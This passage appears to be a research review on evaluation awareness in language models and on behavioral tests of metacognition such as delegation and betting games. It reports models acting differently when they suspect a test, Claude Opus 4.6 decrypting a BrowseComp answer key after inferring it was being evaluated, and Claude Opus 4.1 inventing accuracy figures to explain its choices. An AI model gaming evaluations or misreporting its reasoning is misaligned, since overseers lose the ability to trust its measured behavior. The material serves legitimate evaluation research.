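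| Recognized a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 was the best of the three at recognizing the tests when asked, but counting only the remarks would have made it look the least aware. The increase from 12.5% to 45.5% could partly reflect a greater readiness to call anything a test. The comparison between two conversations avoids that problem, because the model has to choose one of them and would get 50% right by guessing.

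The same system card reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, decided not to formally assess Opus 4.6's alignment at that stage. Apollo received an early version of the model on January 24 and another on January 26. In a statement it co-wrote and endorsed, Apollo said it had found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing but had "observed high levels of verbalized evaluation awareness". It therefore didn't believe it could learn much about the model's alignment "without substantial further experiments", which it expected to take a significant amount of time. The statement concludes that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

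Later accounts, including *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), mention only the high rate of remarks about testing, but Apollo's reasons also included the time that new experiments would have taken. The remarks raised a serious possibility that the model had behaved well because it recognized the tests, so Apollo could learn little from its good behavior. Apollo didn't claim that this was why the model had behaved well.

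Apollo saw many such remarks, while the UK institute saw them in only 2.3% of interactions. The two groups used different tests and may have used different versions of the model. A low rate of remarks on one test therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

### Probing hidden states

A probe uses a model's hidden states, so it doesn't depend on what the model writes. In an August 2026 study, Heidari and colleagues built probes for six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They averaged the difference in hidden states across 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a real user or an evaluator. The probe measures how far a new prompt's hidden state lies in the direction of that average difference.

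They tested the probes on prompts from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, and WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Each model's probe separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer, or stage of processing. At some other layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below chance. Reporting only the best of many layers somewhat overstates a probe's performance, but a control with random directions supports the view that the signal is specific to evaluation.

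MASK and WildChat prompts also differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues reply that they matched the 16 pairs on these features, so the probe is unlikely to depend mainly on them. This defense is reasonable, but a direction learned from the idea of an evaluator might still respond to formal wording.

The six models rarely mentioned tests. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 responses to MASK prompts from each model, and another model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The correlation between the probe's reading and the models' remarks about tests was below 0.19 in every model and layer.

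The correlation could not have been very high, because remarks were rare. Olmo3-32B made the most, in 6.1% of its responses. Even if all of these had been to the prompts that its probe rated most test-like, the correlation would have been only about 0.41. For Nemotron3-49B, which made remarks in 0.17% of its responses, the limit would have been about 0.07. But for four of the six models, the probe's best correlation was no higher than that of a random direction, so there is little sign of a link on individual prompts.

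When Heidari and colleagues shifted the models' hidden states toward the "evaluator" side during a response, three of the four models talked more about being tested. The average rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. This shows that the direction can influence remarks about tests, but not that a model normally uses it to recognize them.

### A model that marks the tests it recognizes

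To check a probe properly, researchers need to know which prompts a model recognized as tests. The source of a prompt doesn't settle this, because a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request. In a November 2026 study, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to solve this by building a model that reveals its recognition through a symbol:

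1. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them.
2. They trained it further on edited responses that kept the symbol but left out any reasoning about the symbol or about being tested.
3. In the main experiments, they told the model that it belonged to the fictional family.

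The symbol then marked recognition that the model didn't put into words. It appeared in 99.7% of responses to MMLU questions and 14.8% of responses to WildChat prompts. When the system prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, the MMLU figure fell to 0.1%, so the symbol depended on more than the format of the questions.

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from hidden states recorded before it appeared. Across four datasets, the median AUROC was 0.66 for the best ordinary probe, 0.72 for the best version of a method that translates hidden states into words, and 0.63 for the best version of a second model trained to answer questions about hidden states. On one of the datasets, none of the three did clearly better than chance.

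A probe built with Heidari and colleagues' method had a median of only 0.485 at the position where the best probes worked. The two studies differed in their research questions as well as their models. A probe can use average differences to separate benchmark prompts from ordinary conversations and still fail to identify which individual prompts a model recognized.

The same probe scored 0.931 on one of the four datasets, a set of difficult reasoning problems, but a surface cue explains the score. Every prompt in this set began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Probes for evaluation awareness can therefore rely on surface cues, much as probes for unanswerable questions do.

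The symbol is an imperfect label too. In the second stage of training, the examples with the symbol came from benchmarks and those without it came from WildChat, so the near-perfect rate on MMLU may partly reflect the model learning to mark anything that looks like a benchmark. These results are a reason to distrust current probes for detecting silent recognition, but they don't establish how often it occurs in ordinary models.

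### What could give a metacognition test away

No study appears to have measured whether models recognize calibration or abstention prompts specifically, so applying these findings to metacognition tests is an inference. The closest evidence comes from the original Qwen3.5-27B, before Donnelly and colleagues trained it to use the symbol. Remarks that it was dealing with a test question appeared in 43% of its responses to TruthfulQA and 34.5% of those to MMLU, compared with 7.5% for WildChat.

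But the model may not have believed that anyone was testing *it*. Donnelly and colleagues separately counted remarks about an intention to evaluate, and found them in only 2.5% of the TruthfulQA responses and none of the MMLU responses. An exam question could also come from a student who wants help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that the real conversations a classifier mistook for tests largely involved users informally testing a model or asking for help with schoolwork.

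Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, sorted the reasons that six small models gave for suspecting a test. They used four categories from Needham and colleagues: a test-like format, artificial details, memory of a known benchmark, and reasoning about the purpose of the prompt. Format and artificial details made up over 90% of the reasons from models with fewer than 5 billion parameters. For the largest models tested, which had 12 to 14 billion parameters, those two categories made up about 60% of the reasons, while memory and reasoning about purpose made up about 35%. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and models larger than these may rely on other clues.

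Metacognition tests offer clues in all four categories. The table lists five features that could mark them, with the closest equivalent in ordinary use.

| Feature | In a test | In ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a percentage | "Give your confidence from 0 to 100" | "How sure are you?" |
| Option to abstain | "I don't know" listed among the answers | "Tell me if you don't know" |
| Stated penalty | Points lost for a wrong answer | A warning that a mistake would be expensive |
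| Trick question | An invented drug or a deleted number | A user's honest mistake |
| No user context | A question with no reason for asking it | A quick factual lookup |

Many tests have several of these features at once. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) directly asks models for a probability. In one condition of *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), which tests models that process images and video, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses four, and declining to answer earns nothing. The prompt also tells the model to answer only if it is more than 80% confident. Users rarely write prompts like these. Kalai and colleagues propose putting such instructions in mainstream benchmarks. If developers do this, future training data will probably contain more examples of them, and models may learn to associate the wording with tests.

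A trick question alone is weaker evidence of a test, because real users also ask questions with false premises, as CREPE shows. A lack of context may be stronger evidence. To detect tests, Li and colleagues ask, among other things, whether a slightly wrong answer would harm anyone and whether the person asking seems to know what a good answer looks like. Given only a question about the date of a minor treaty, a model could easily infer that the answer is probably needed only for grading.

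The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates clues that come from the task from clues that come from the environment around it. In a metacognition test, the lack of a user is an environmental clue, which a researcher could address by adding a realistic one. The researcher would still have to ask for a confidence percentage, and that request is a clue from the task. Telling the model that the conversation is real may not help much either. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models still indicated that they were in an evaluation 15% to 55% of the time after a system prompt had told them they were deployed.

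A fairly simple experiment could measure how much each feature matters. Researchers would take real questions that people had asked a chatbot and make several versions of each, adding one feature at a time. They would then ask models whether each version came from a test. Because the underlying question stays the same, any increase in how likely models are to say yes would show the effect of the added feature. Comparing "How sure are you?" with a request for a number from 0 to 100 would show whether models react to any question about confidence or only to exam-like wording. In separate runs, the models would just answer the questions, and researchers would check whether they mentioned being tested without being asked.

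Even a model that recognized every version might report the same confidence in all of them. According to Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Nayan and colleagues found that the ability to recognize a test and the ability to act on that recognition vary independently.

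## Do models show more humility when they recognize a test?

Suppose a model declines 30 of 100 medical questions in a benchmark but only 10 of the same questions when patients ask them. It may have recognized the benchmark and become more careful. But if the benchmark's prompt included a penalty for wrong answers, the model may only have followed the instructions. It might be just as careful with a patient who said a mistake would be dangerous.

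Recognizing a test, acting differently because of it, and following a scoring rule in the prompt are therefore separate. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) similarly distinguishes between recognizing a test, mentioning it in the reasoning, and acting on it.

### Following a rule that the prompt states

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how far prompt wording alone can make a model more selective about when to answer. They instructed the model to state its confidence in each answer and to follow five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. They also told it that a right answer would score +1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" +0.4. These scores appeared only in the prompt and weren't used for training.

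Abstaining earns 0.4 points instead of zero, which raises the threshold for answering from 50% to 70%. At 70%, an answer also earns 0.4 points on average (0.7 − 0.3).

The researchers gave GPT-5 mini factual questions from PopQA, many of them about obscure subjects. Whenever the model abstained, they asked for its best guess to check whether it had declined a question it would have got wrong. The last column of the table is the share of would-be errors that the model declined minus the share of would-be correct answers that it declined.

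| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong, of those answered | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53% | 4 points |
| Full I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% | 44 points |
| Without the payoffs | 76% | 43% | 33 points |
| Without the principles | 68% | 42% | 38 points |
| Without the confidence request | 25% | 26% | 30 points |

With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right, so the prompt led it to decline selectively. Both the payoffs and the principles helped, and for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B the principles improved selectivity more than any other single addition.

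None of this is deception. The researchers wrote the rule and know why the model abstains more, so its behavior doesn't give them a false belief. Similarly, a student who guesses less on an exam that deducts points for mistakes isn't deceiving the examiner. The 56% figure could still mislead someone who assumes GPT-5 mini would be equally careful with an ordinary question, but the fault would lie with whoever reported the figure without the payoffs.

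GPT-5 mini also followed the rule loosely. About 64% of its answers under the full prompt were right, below the 70% threshold. It would have scored about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 for declining every question. In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100. A model should then answer only if it is more than 99% sure, yet about 42% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong, as before. When they instead offered 40 points for abstaining, even a right answer could never score as much, but the model still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right. It seems to respond more to the prompt's general message than to the scoring arithmetic.

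A prompt like I-CALM's may also make a model suspect a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, in agentic scenarios, removing metacognitive instructions from the system prompt eliminated awareness of the test, even in capable models. If I-CALM's principles have a similar effect, comparing the full prompt with a plain question can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of recognizing a test. A researcher could check by having a realistic user state the same stakes. If the model abstains just as often, it is probably following the rule.

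### Does recognition change behavior?

Most of the evidence concerns safety, and the findings conflict. In one approach, researchers edit a model's written reasoning to add or remove a remark about being tested, then let the model continue and see whether it acts differently.

Heidari and colleagues summarize two studies of this kind. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning about being tested lowered the rate of covert actions, which a model hides from its overseers. Some of the apparent benefit of training against such behavior may therefore have come from models recognizing the tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted similar remarks into the reasoning of open-weight models and found only a limited effect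 on the models' behavior in benchmarks.

These results can both be right, because the studies measured different behavior in different models. The findings of Aranguri and Bloom (2026) are closer to those of Schoen and colleagues. Heidari and colleagues report that Aranguri and Bloom found that models that mentioned being tested tended to behave more safely, and that such remarks caused one model, Kimi K2.5, to refuse more requests on the safety benchmark FORTRESS. The correlation across models is weaker evidence than the experiment on Kimi, since models that mention tests may differ from the others in many ways.

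Editing a model's reasoning measures the effect of a remark about being tested, so it can miss recognition that the model doesn't state. Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about how evaluations are designed, and the models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without mentioning that they were being tested. Articles about calibration tests in training data could conceivably have a similar effect on metacognition scores, but this experiment didn't test that.

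In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) changed the models' weights instead. They trained a probe to identify reasoning about being tested, found the 800 rows of weights that most closely matched the probe, and adjusted those rows to make such reasoning more or less common. On one set of harmful requests, the first adjustment raised the share of QwQ-32B's responses that showed awareness of a test from 17.7% to 57.9%, and the second lowered it to 0.8%.

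They then gave three models 150 pairs of harmful tasks. In one pair, the model had to forge a transcript, from Stanford University in one version and from a fictional "Test University" in the other. The table shows how often the models carried out the versions with real names.

| | Unedited | Less test awareness | More test awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
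| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Qwen3 fits the usual worry that models behave better when they recognize a test. It did more than twice as many harmful tasks when the researchers suppressed its test awareness. The other two models did more harmful tasks when the researchers increased theirs. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that these models may have been trying to please the examiner, or may have assumed that their actions would have no consequences. Rates were higher throughout in the fictional versions, but they changed in the same directions when the researchers altered test awareness.

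On two other sets of harmful requests, however, Abdelnabi and Salem saw no significant change in how often the models complied, which they think may be because the automated judge was unreliable. Their method also adjusts hundreds of rows of weights, so it could change something besides test awareness.

### Thirty-seven open models

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 200 harmful requests, changing the prompts rather than the models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests when there was no added framing, 13.2% when the prompt said a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said the situation was real.

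Nayan and colleagues rightly treat both drops as evidence that framing changes behavior. But predicting ordinary use from a test requires comparing "graded" with "real", and those averages are only one point apart. Perhaps any sentence that stresses the seriousness of a request makes models more careful. The effects also differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. For example, calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points in Qwen2 7B. Of the 140 combinations of model and framing, 21 showed a statistically significant effect.

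The results also depended on the grading method. When Nayan and colleagues classified the same kind of responses by keywords instead of with a language model, only one of the 140 effects was significant. A study of humility would face the same problem, because a keyword search for "I don't know" would miss many other expressions of doubt.

In a separate experiment, one 8-billion-parameter model received 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. It refused outright 16.5% of the realistic requests and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones. Compliance rose only from 11.2% to 11.4%, because ambiguous replies replaced most of the lost refusals. Reporting only refusals would have made the change look more dangerous than it was.

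Nayan and colleagues also compared their measures across models to see whether models that recognize tests better also change their behavior more. Only one of 15 correlations was significant, so they conclude that recognition, behavior and the ability to control either are largely separate. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) likewise found that internal signs of recognition diverged from behavior in 11 open models, in ways that differed between model families.

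"Largely separate" is probably fair, but "independent" would go too far. With about 35 models, a correlation of 0.3 could easily fail to reach significance. The one significant correlation, between recognizing tests and resisting the effects of safety framing, was strong at −0.79. At face value, this means the models that recognized tests best also tended to be the most influenced by framing.

Other evidence is more tentative. Jonnalagadda (2026), an unreviewed draft, collected 32,170 responses to study how framing in the prompt affects refusal. The accompanying forum post, *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, reports that the framing predicted changes in refusal more reliably than remarks in the models' reasoning did. Some of the comparisons were between prompts taken from tests and prompts taken from ordinary use, so differences in what the prompts asked for could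 explain part of the result. Kaplan trained two small models on harmful advice and found that their answers to the most test-like questions changed at least as much as their other answers. This is mildly reassuring, although Kaplan doesn't rule out an effect.

### From refusing to admitting ignorance

None of these studies reports how the same model's calibration, or its abstention on questions it can't answer, differs between a test and ordinary use. I-CALM measures both, but it changes the rule stated in the prompt. Applying the safety results to humility therefore takes some guesswork. Du and Hu compared the internal directions associated with refusing a harmful request and declining an unanswerable one, and their results suggest that the two have little in common inside a model.

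The direction of any effect is also hard to predict, because it may depend on what a model thinks the test is for. In its reasoning about FORTRESS requests, Qwen3-32B sometimes wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that the user was testing its boundaries. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it made the first kind of remark. This is a correlation, and the requests that prompt each remark may differ, but it could help explain why test awareness made some models safer and others less safe.

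Recognizing a test could also change how much humility a model shows. A model might abstain more if it thinks a prompt is testing its honesty, and guess more if it thinks the prompt is testing its knowledge, since most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". A knowledge benchmark could therefore make a model look less humble than it is in ordinary use.

In rare cases, recognizing a test can also lead a model to give an answer when it might otherwise have admitted that it couldn't find one. Heidari and colleagues describe a report by Coleman (2026) on how Claude Opus 4.6 handled BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In two cases, after ordinary searching had failed, the model inferred that it was in an evaluation, worked out which one, and decrypted the answer key. It tried something similar in 16 other cases.

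### Why one abstention rate can't reveal another

Suppose a model abstains on 60% of questions when it recognizes a test and on 20% when it doesn't, and it recognizes 70% of the questions in a benchmark as test questions. Its measured abstention rate is

0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 20% = 42% + 6% = 48%

In ordinary use, the model will abstain on 20% of similar questions if it never mistakes a real conversation for a test, and on 24% if it makes that mistake in one conversation out of ten. The benchmark rate is at least twice as high in both cases.

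But someone who sees only the 48% can't work backwards to the 20%, because very different models would produce the same score:

| Recognizes a test | Abstains when it does | Abstains when it doesn't | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 60% | 20% | 48% |
| 60% of the time | 80% | 0% | 48% |
| Any share of the time | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| 40% of the time | 30% | 60% | 48% |

The model in the last row guesses more when it recognizes a test, so the benchmark makes it look bolder than it is. Even if the researcher knew that the model recognized exactly 70% of the questions as a test, its abstention rate on the rest could still be anything from 0% (if it abstained on 69% of the questions it recognized) to 100% (if it abstained on 26% of them).

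Even if the researcher knew all three numbers in the first row, they couldn't conclude that recognition *caused* any abstention. Suppose the benchmark consists of 70 trick questions about invented drugs and 30 ordinary questions. The model might recognize every trick question as a test and none of the ordinary ones, but abstain on 60% of the trick questions and 20% of the ordinary ones no matter who asks. It would then abstain on 48% of the 100 questions whether they came from the benchmark or from real users.

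QwQ-32B shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Before Abdelnabi and Salem edited the model, it carried out 16.4% of harmful tasks when its reasoning suggested that it had noticed a test and 38.8% when it didn't. But when they increased its test awareness, on a different set of tasks, it complied more often, not less. They think the original gap arose because the tasks that prompted no suspicion were probably less harmful to begin with.

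### A two-by-two experiment

To find out what recognition does, a researcher has to ask the same questions with and without signs of a test. It also matters whether the model knows the answers, since abstaining is good judgment only when it doesn't. Combining the two gives four conditions:

1. The researcher asks the model each question ten times without letting it decline. Questions it gets right at least nine times count as known, and those it gets right at most once count as unknown. The rest are left out. Half of the attempts should have test cues, in case the cues affect accuracy.
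2. The researcher writes two versions of every remaining question. One looks like an exam item, and the other comes from a user who explains why they need the answer. Both give the model the same permission to decline and state the same stakes, if any.
3. The model answers each version in a new conversation, and the researcher records whether it abstains.
4. In separate conversations, the researcher asks the model whether each version comes from a test, to check that the cues worked.

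The stakes are kept the same in both versions so that the researcher doesn't mistake a model following a stated rule for one reacting to the test. The table shows abstention rates for three invented models. The models know the answers to half of the questions, so all three abstain on 48% of the test versions.

| | Test cues, unknown | Test cues, known | No cues, unknown | No cues, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
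| Steady model | 80% | 16% | 80% | 16% |
| Bolder without cues | 80% | 16% | 38% | 2% |
| Careless without cues | 80% | 16% | 20% | 20% |

The bolder model and the careless one both abstain on 20% of the questions without cues, so their overall abstention rates make them look equally bad. But the bolder model still mostly declines questions it would get wrong. Its d', which measures how well it separates those from questions it would get right, is about 1.8 with cues and 1.7 without, so a user could probably make it more careful by asking. The careless model's d' falls to zero without cues, so asking it to abstain more would make it withhold right answers at the same rate as wrong ones.

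A model may react to a prompt's format without recognizing its purpose. Nayan and colleagues varied the two separately and found that several models that had seemed to recognize tests were recognizing the format instead. Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC for telling tests from real use fell from 0.644 to 0.491, about chance. A fuller version of the experiment would therefore put some real users' questions in an exam format and some test questions in casual language. The two versions should also contain similar amounts of added text, since the sentences about graders and the sentences about real situations increased models' caution about equally.

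The fourth step also allows a rough estimate of how much recognition itself affects abstention. Suppose the cues raise the recognition rate from 10% to 70%, and the abstention rate rises from 24% to 48%. If the cues affect abstention only through recognition, recognition raises the abstention rate by 24 ÷ 0.6, or 40 percentage points, the difference between the 60% and 20% in the original example. That assumption could easily be wrong, because an exam format might encourage short, definite answers even from a model that never considers whether it is being tested.

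Detecting small differences would take a fairly large study. With 200 known and 200 unknown questions, and assuming independent responses, chance could move the difference between two abstention rates near 50% by about 10 points in either direction. For a change in the gap between known and unknown questions, the margin is about 14 points. Asking each question several times would help, but adding new questions would help more, because a model's answers to the same question tend to be alike.

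The version without cues is useful only to the extent that it resembles ordinary use. If the model still recognizes half of those prompts as tests, its abstention rate doesn't show how often it would abstain with real users. The researcher then needs more natural prompts or another way to keep the model from behaving differently when it recognizes a test.

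## Are behavioral measures harder to game than verbal ones?

Animals can't rate their confidence from 0 to 100, so psychologists study their metacognition through the choices they make. Some AI researchers have adopted this approach, hoping that acting on self-knowledge is harder to fake than talking about it.

### Opt-outs, bets and the associative objection

In an opt-out task, an animal is given problems of varying difficulty and may skip any of them. In 1995, the psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues described a dolphin that had learned to make one response to a tone of 2,100 hertz and another to any lower tone. A third response let it decline the trial. The dolphin declined most often when the tone was only slightly below 2,100 hertz, where it had trouble telling the two kinds apart.

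The dolphin may have known that it was unsure, or it may have learned to avoid tones in that range because it had often responded wrongly to them and missed a reward. A device that measured pitch and skipped everything between 2,050 and 2,099 hertz would behave in much the same way without monitoring its own uncertainty. The associative objection is that the animal may link certain stimuli with punishment and never judge its own state of mind.

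Later experiments tried to rule this out. In a 2001 study by Robert Hampton, monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, chose either to take a memory test on it or to skip the test for a less attractive reward. They had to choose before the test pictures appeared, so those pictures could not prompt them to skip. The monkeys did worse on trials where they had to take the test than on trials where they chose to take it. In a 2007 study by Nate Kornell and colleagues, monkeys learned to bet on their perceptual judgments, then placed sensible bets on a new memory task, where they had no history of punishment to guide them.

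For a language model, the objection is harder to answer because hardly any question is new in that sense. The model has read a lot of text about what people find difficult, and its developers may have penalized wrong answers on similar questions. A model that declines every question about the date of a minor treaty could be doing what the pitch-measuring device does. This is a serious possibility because Moran and Whiting found that 20 models largely share one sense of difficulty.

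### Answer the question or pass it on

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted the animal tasks into two games. The Delegate Game works as follows:

1. The model answers every question in an ordinary test. Ackerman records which answers are right and, if the developer makes them available, the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers.
2. A new prompt introduces a teammate and shows 50 other questions. It gives the model's own earlier answers without saying whether they were right. For the teammate, it says which answers were right without giving the answers.
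3. The model sees a new question and either answers it or delegates it to the teammate. Its goal is to maximize the number of questions the team gets right.
4. Ackerman checks whether the model tends to delegate the questions that it got wrong in step 1.

The best choice depends on the teammate's accuracy. If the teammate is right 40% of the time, the model should answer whenever its own chance of being right is above 40%. The prompt never asks for a confidence rating, so the model gains nothing by sounding modest.

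Ackerman tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 on SimpleQA and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, each in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. To address the associative objection, Ackerman controlled for visible features of each question: its subject, length, share of characters that aren't letters, and either its human-rated difficulty or the type of answer it needs. For some models, the analysis also controls for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right. The resulting measure is the partial correlation between delegating a question and having got it wrong earlier.

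Many models had a statistically significant correlation, but few had one on all four versions of the questions. Newer models generally did better, but even the highest correlation was weak, at about 0.3. If a model got half of the questions right in the first test and kept half of all the questions in the game, a simple correlation of 0.3 would mean that it kept 65% of the questions it had got right and 35% of those it had got wrong.

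Whether an answer was right is a rough guide to how sure a model was, because a model can guess correctly or be confidently wrong. Ackerman therefore also used entropy, a measure of how evenly the model had spread its probability over the multiple-choice options. Entropy's correlation with delegation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, which suggests that some models use information about their own uncertainty when they delegate.

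The models also used visible cues, which often predicted delegation at least as well as the models' uncertainty did. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For instance, several models delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on those. A model that had learned only from its own mistakes wouldn't do this, so these models seem to have picked up a belief about which questions are hard from elsewhere.

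Some of the successes could have a more mechanical explanation. In the main version of the game, the model writes either an answer or a letter that means "delegate". If it leans strongly toward one answer, it may write that answer instead of the delegation letter for that reason alone, and so appear to have assessed itself. Ackerman tested this with a version in which the model first states only whether it will answer or delegate. Among models that had done well in the main game, the correlation with entropy generally persisted but became smaller.

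Self-knowledge rarely helped the team. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the only model that ever beat both simple strategies, answering everything and delegating everything. It did so by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

### Anticipating an answer

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answers. The model sees a question from the first test, but not its answer. It is told, truthfully or not, that this answer was wrong and is asked for a different one. To comply reliably, the model has to work out what it probably said and avoid repeating it.

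Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is different. Ackerman measured this with a neutral version that says the earlier response was lost in transmission, and calculated

normalized lift = (change rate in the game − change rate in the neutral version) ÷ (100% − change rate in the neutral version)

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game has a lift of 30 ÷ 80, or 0.375. A model with perfect knowledge of its earlier answers would have a lift of 1. The best models in the study changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

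Ackerman looked for signs of three strategies that could raise a model's lift without the model predicting anything. If a model chose at random, its accuracy on questions it had first got wrong would be no better than chance. If it picked implausible options, it wouldn't favor the option it had ranked second in the first test. If it made its choices noisier, entropy would rise. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had a higher change rate that none of these strategies could explain on both multiple-choice sets.

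Success in this game doesn't require a model to know whether its answer was right, because the prompt includes that information. The skill also seems easy to train. Users often tell chatbots that an answer is wrong, and a developer could reward a model for replying with its second choice. Such training may be why the three successful models all come from OpenAI, although the study doesn't test that explanation.

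Grok 3's results show that the skills can be separate. After delegating a SimpleQA question, it sometimes included the answer it would have given, which often matched its answer in the first test. But in the Second Chance Game, it changed its answers to the same questions no more often than in the neutral version.

### Knowledge added in post-training

Ackerman warns that developers may have trained some models to know which kinds of questions they are good or bad at. Such a model could delegate sensibly by recalling a fact about itself, such as "I'm bad at chemistry". Ackerman (2026) repeated when presenting the work at a conference that this possibility can't be fully ruled out.

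Ackerman gives two reasonable but not decisive reasons to doubt that training explains all of the models' success. The first is that models from several companies succeeded, but companies often use similar training methods. The second is that the models did as well on obscure facts, which developers are unlikely to have prepared them for, as on reasoning problems. But a model can learn that it tends to get obscure facts wrong without having trained on the particular facts in the test.

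*Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same games with 11 models, makes a stronger claim about the role of training, concluding that the models most likely learned to use a confidence signal through reinforcement learning aimed at calibration. If so, the games may measure a real ability that developers have already trained, at least indirectly.

The interim report also shows how much a behavioral score can depend on a model's overall tendency to delegate. It first counted a model as successful if it was more accurate on the questions it kept than in the first test. By this standard, eight of the 11 models succeeded on GPQA but only two on SimpleQA. Yet when the report measured the correlation between delegating and earlier errors, most models showed some self-knowledge on every question set. GPT-4o had failed on SimpleQA partly because it kept too many questions,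 and Claude 3 Haiku because it delegated too many. A developer could therefore improve the accuracy-based score by making a model delegate more or less often, without improving its ability to recognize its errors.

### Choices compared with words

Ackerman also asked the models how confident they were that they would get each question right. Their decisions in the Delegate Game usually depended less on visible difficulty and more on the model's own entropy than their stated confidence did. This is the most direct evidence for behavioral measures, since the comparison uses the same models and questions.

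But having the model act was not enough by itself to rule out reliance on surface cues. Ackerman also tried a simpler game with no teammate, in which the model gained a point for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer, and could pass. Decisions to pass followed general difficulty more closely than decisions to delegate did, with an AUC about 0.07 higher. So the plain opt-out task, which most resembles an ordinary abstention benchmark, was easier to play using surface cues. The teammate probably helped because the model had to compare itself with someone else.

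Explanations can be even less reliable than confidence ratings. When the prompt allowed Claude Opus 4.1 to explain its choices, it sometimes made up a figure for its accuracy on earlier questions. In one reply the figure was 22%, and the model delegated the question. In another it was 64%, and the model answered the question itself. Someone who read only one of these explanations might have taken it for careful self-assessment.

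Behavioral tests can also underestimate a model's metacognition. Some models rarely delegated even when the teammate had got every earlier question right. Ackerman found a bias toward answering in nearly every test of the OpenAI models and thinks it may explain GPT-5's weak result. A model that almost never delegates leaves researchers few delegations to analyze, so its low score may reflect a trained tendency not to delegate rather than poor monitoring.

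### Five ways to ask about the same question

One response to these problems is to use several measures. Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, gives a model the same question in five separate conversations, each with a different way of showing doubt:

| Channel | What the model does | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Wager | Answers and bets 1 to 10 points | Wins or loses the bet |
| Opt-out | Answers or skips | +3 if right, −1 if wrong, +1 for skipping |
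| Choice of difficulty | Picks a harder or an easier question | Harder: +5 or −3. Easier: +1 or 0 |
| Tools | Answers, or uses a calculator, a search engine, an expert or a flag for review | None |
| Plain answer | Answers freely, while software counts hedges, caveats and length | None |

A game's scoring rules affect what its score means. If a model has probability p of being right and bets w points, it can expect to win w × (2p − 1). The best bet is therefore 10 whenever p is above 50% and 1 whenever it is below, so a model that is 55% sure should bet as much as one that is 99% sure. Wang acknowledges that this isn't a proper scoring rule, but still treats the bets as probabilities when calculating ECE, so a model that plays the betting game perfectly can look badly overconfident. In the opt-out channel, answering has a higher expected score than skipping when 3p − (1 − p) is above 1, which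 again requires p to be above 50%.

To measure agreement, Wang ranks the questions by how much doubt a model shows in each channel, then averages the correlations between all ten pairs of channels. The result would be 1 if every channel ranked the questions identically. For the eight models with enough data, it ranged from −0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.36 for DeepSeek R1, with an average of about 0.09. (One of the eight, Qwen 3 235B, is a model that Wang elsewhere lists as excluded because every request to it failed.)

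These values seem too low to indicate genuine metacognition, at least for most of the models, though Wang takes them as a sign of it. A model whose bets are only weakly related to which questions it skips doesn't appear to use one stable judgment of its own uncertainty. But low agreement doesn't prove that self-knowledge is absent, because the measures are crude. Skipping is a yes-or-no choice, and a model that almost never skips provides little variation to compare with its bets.

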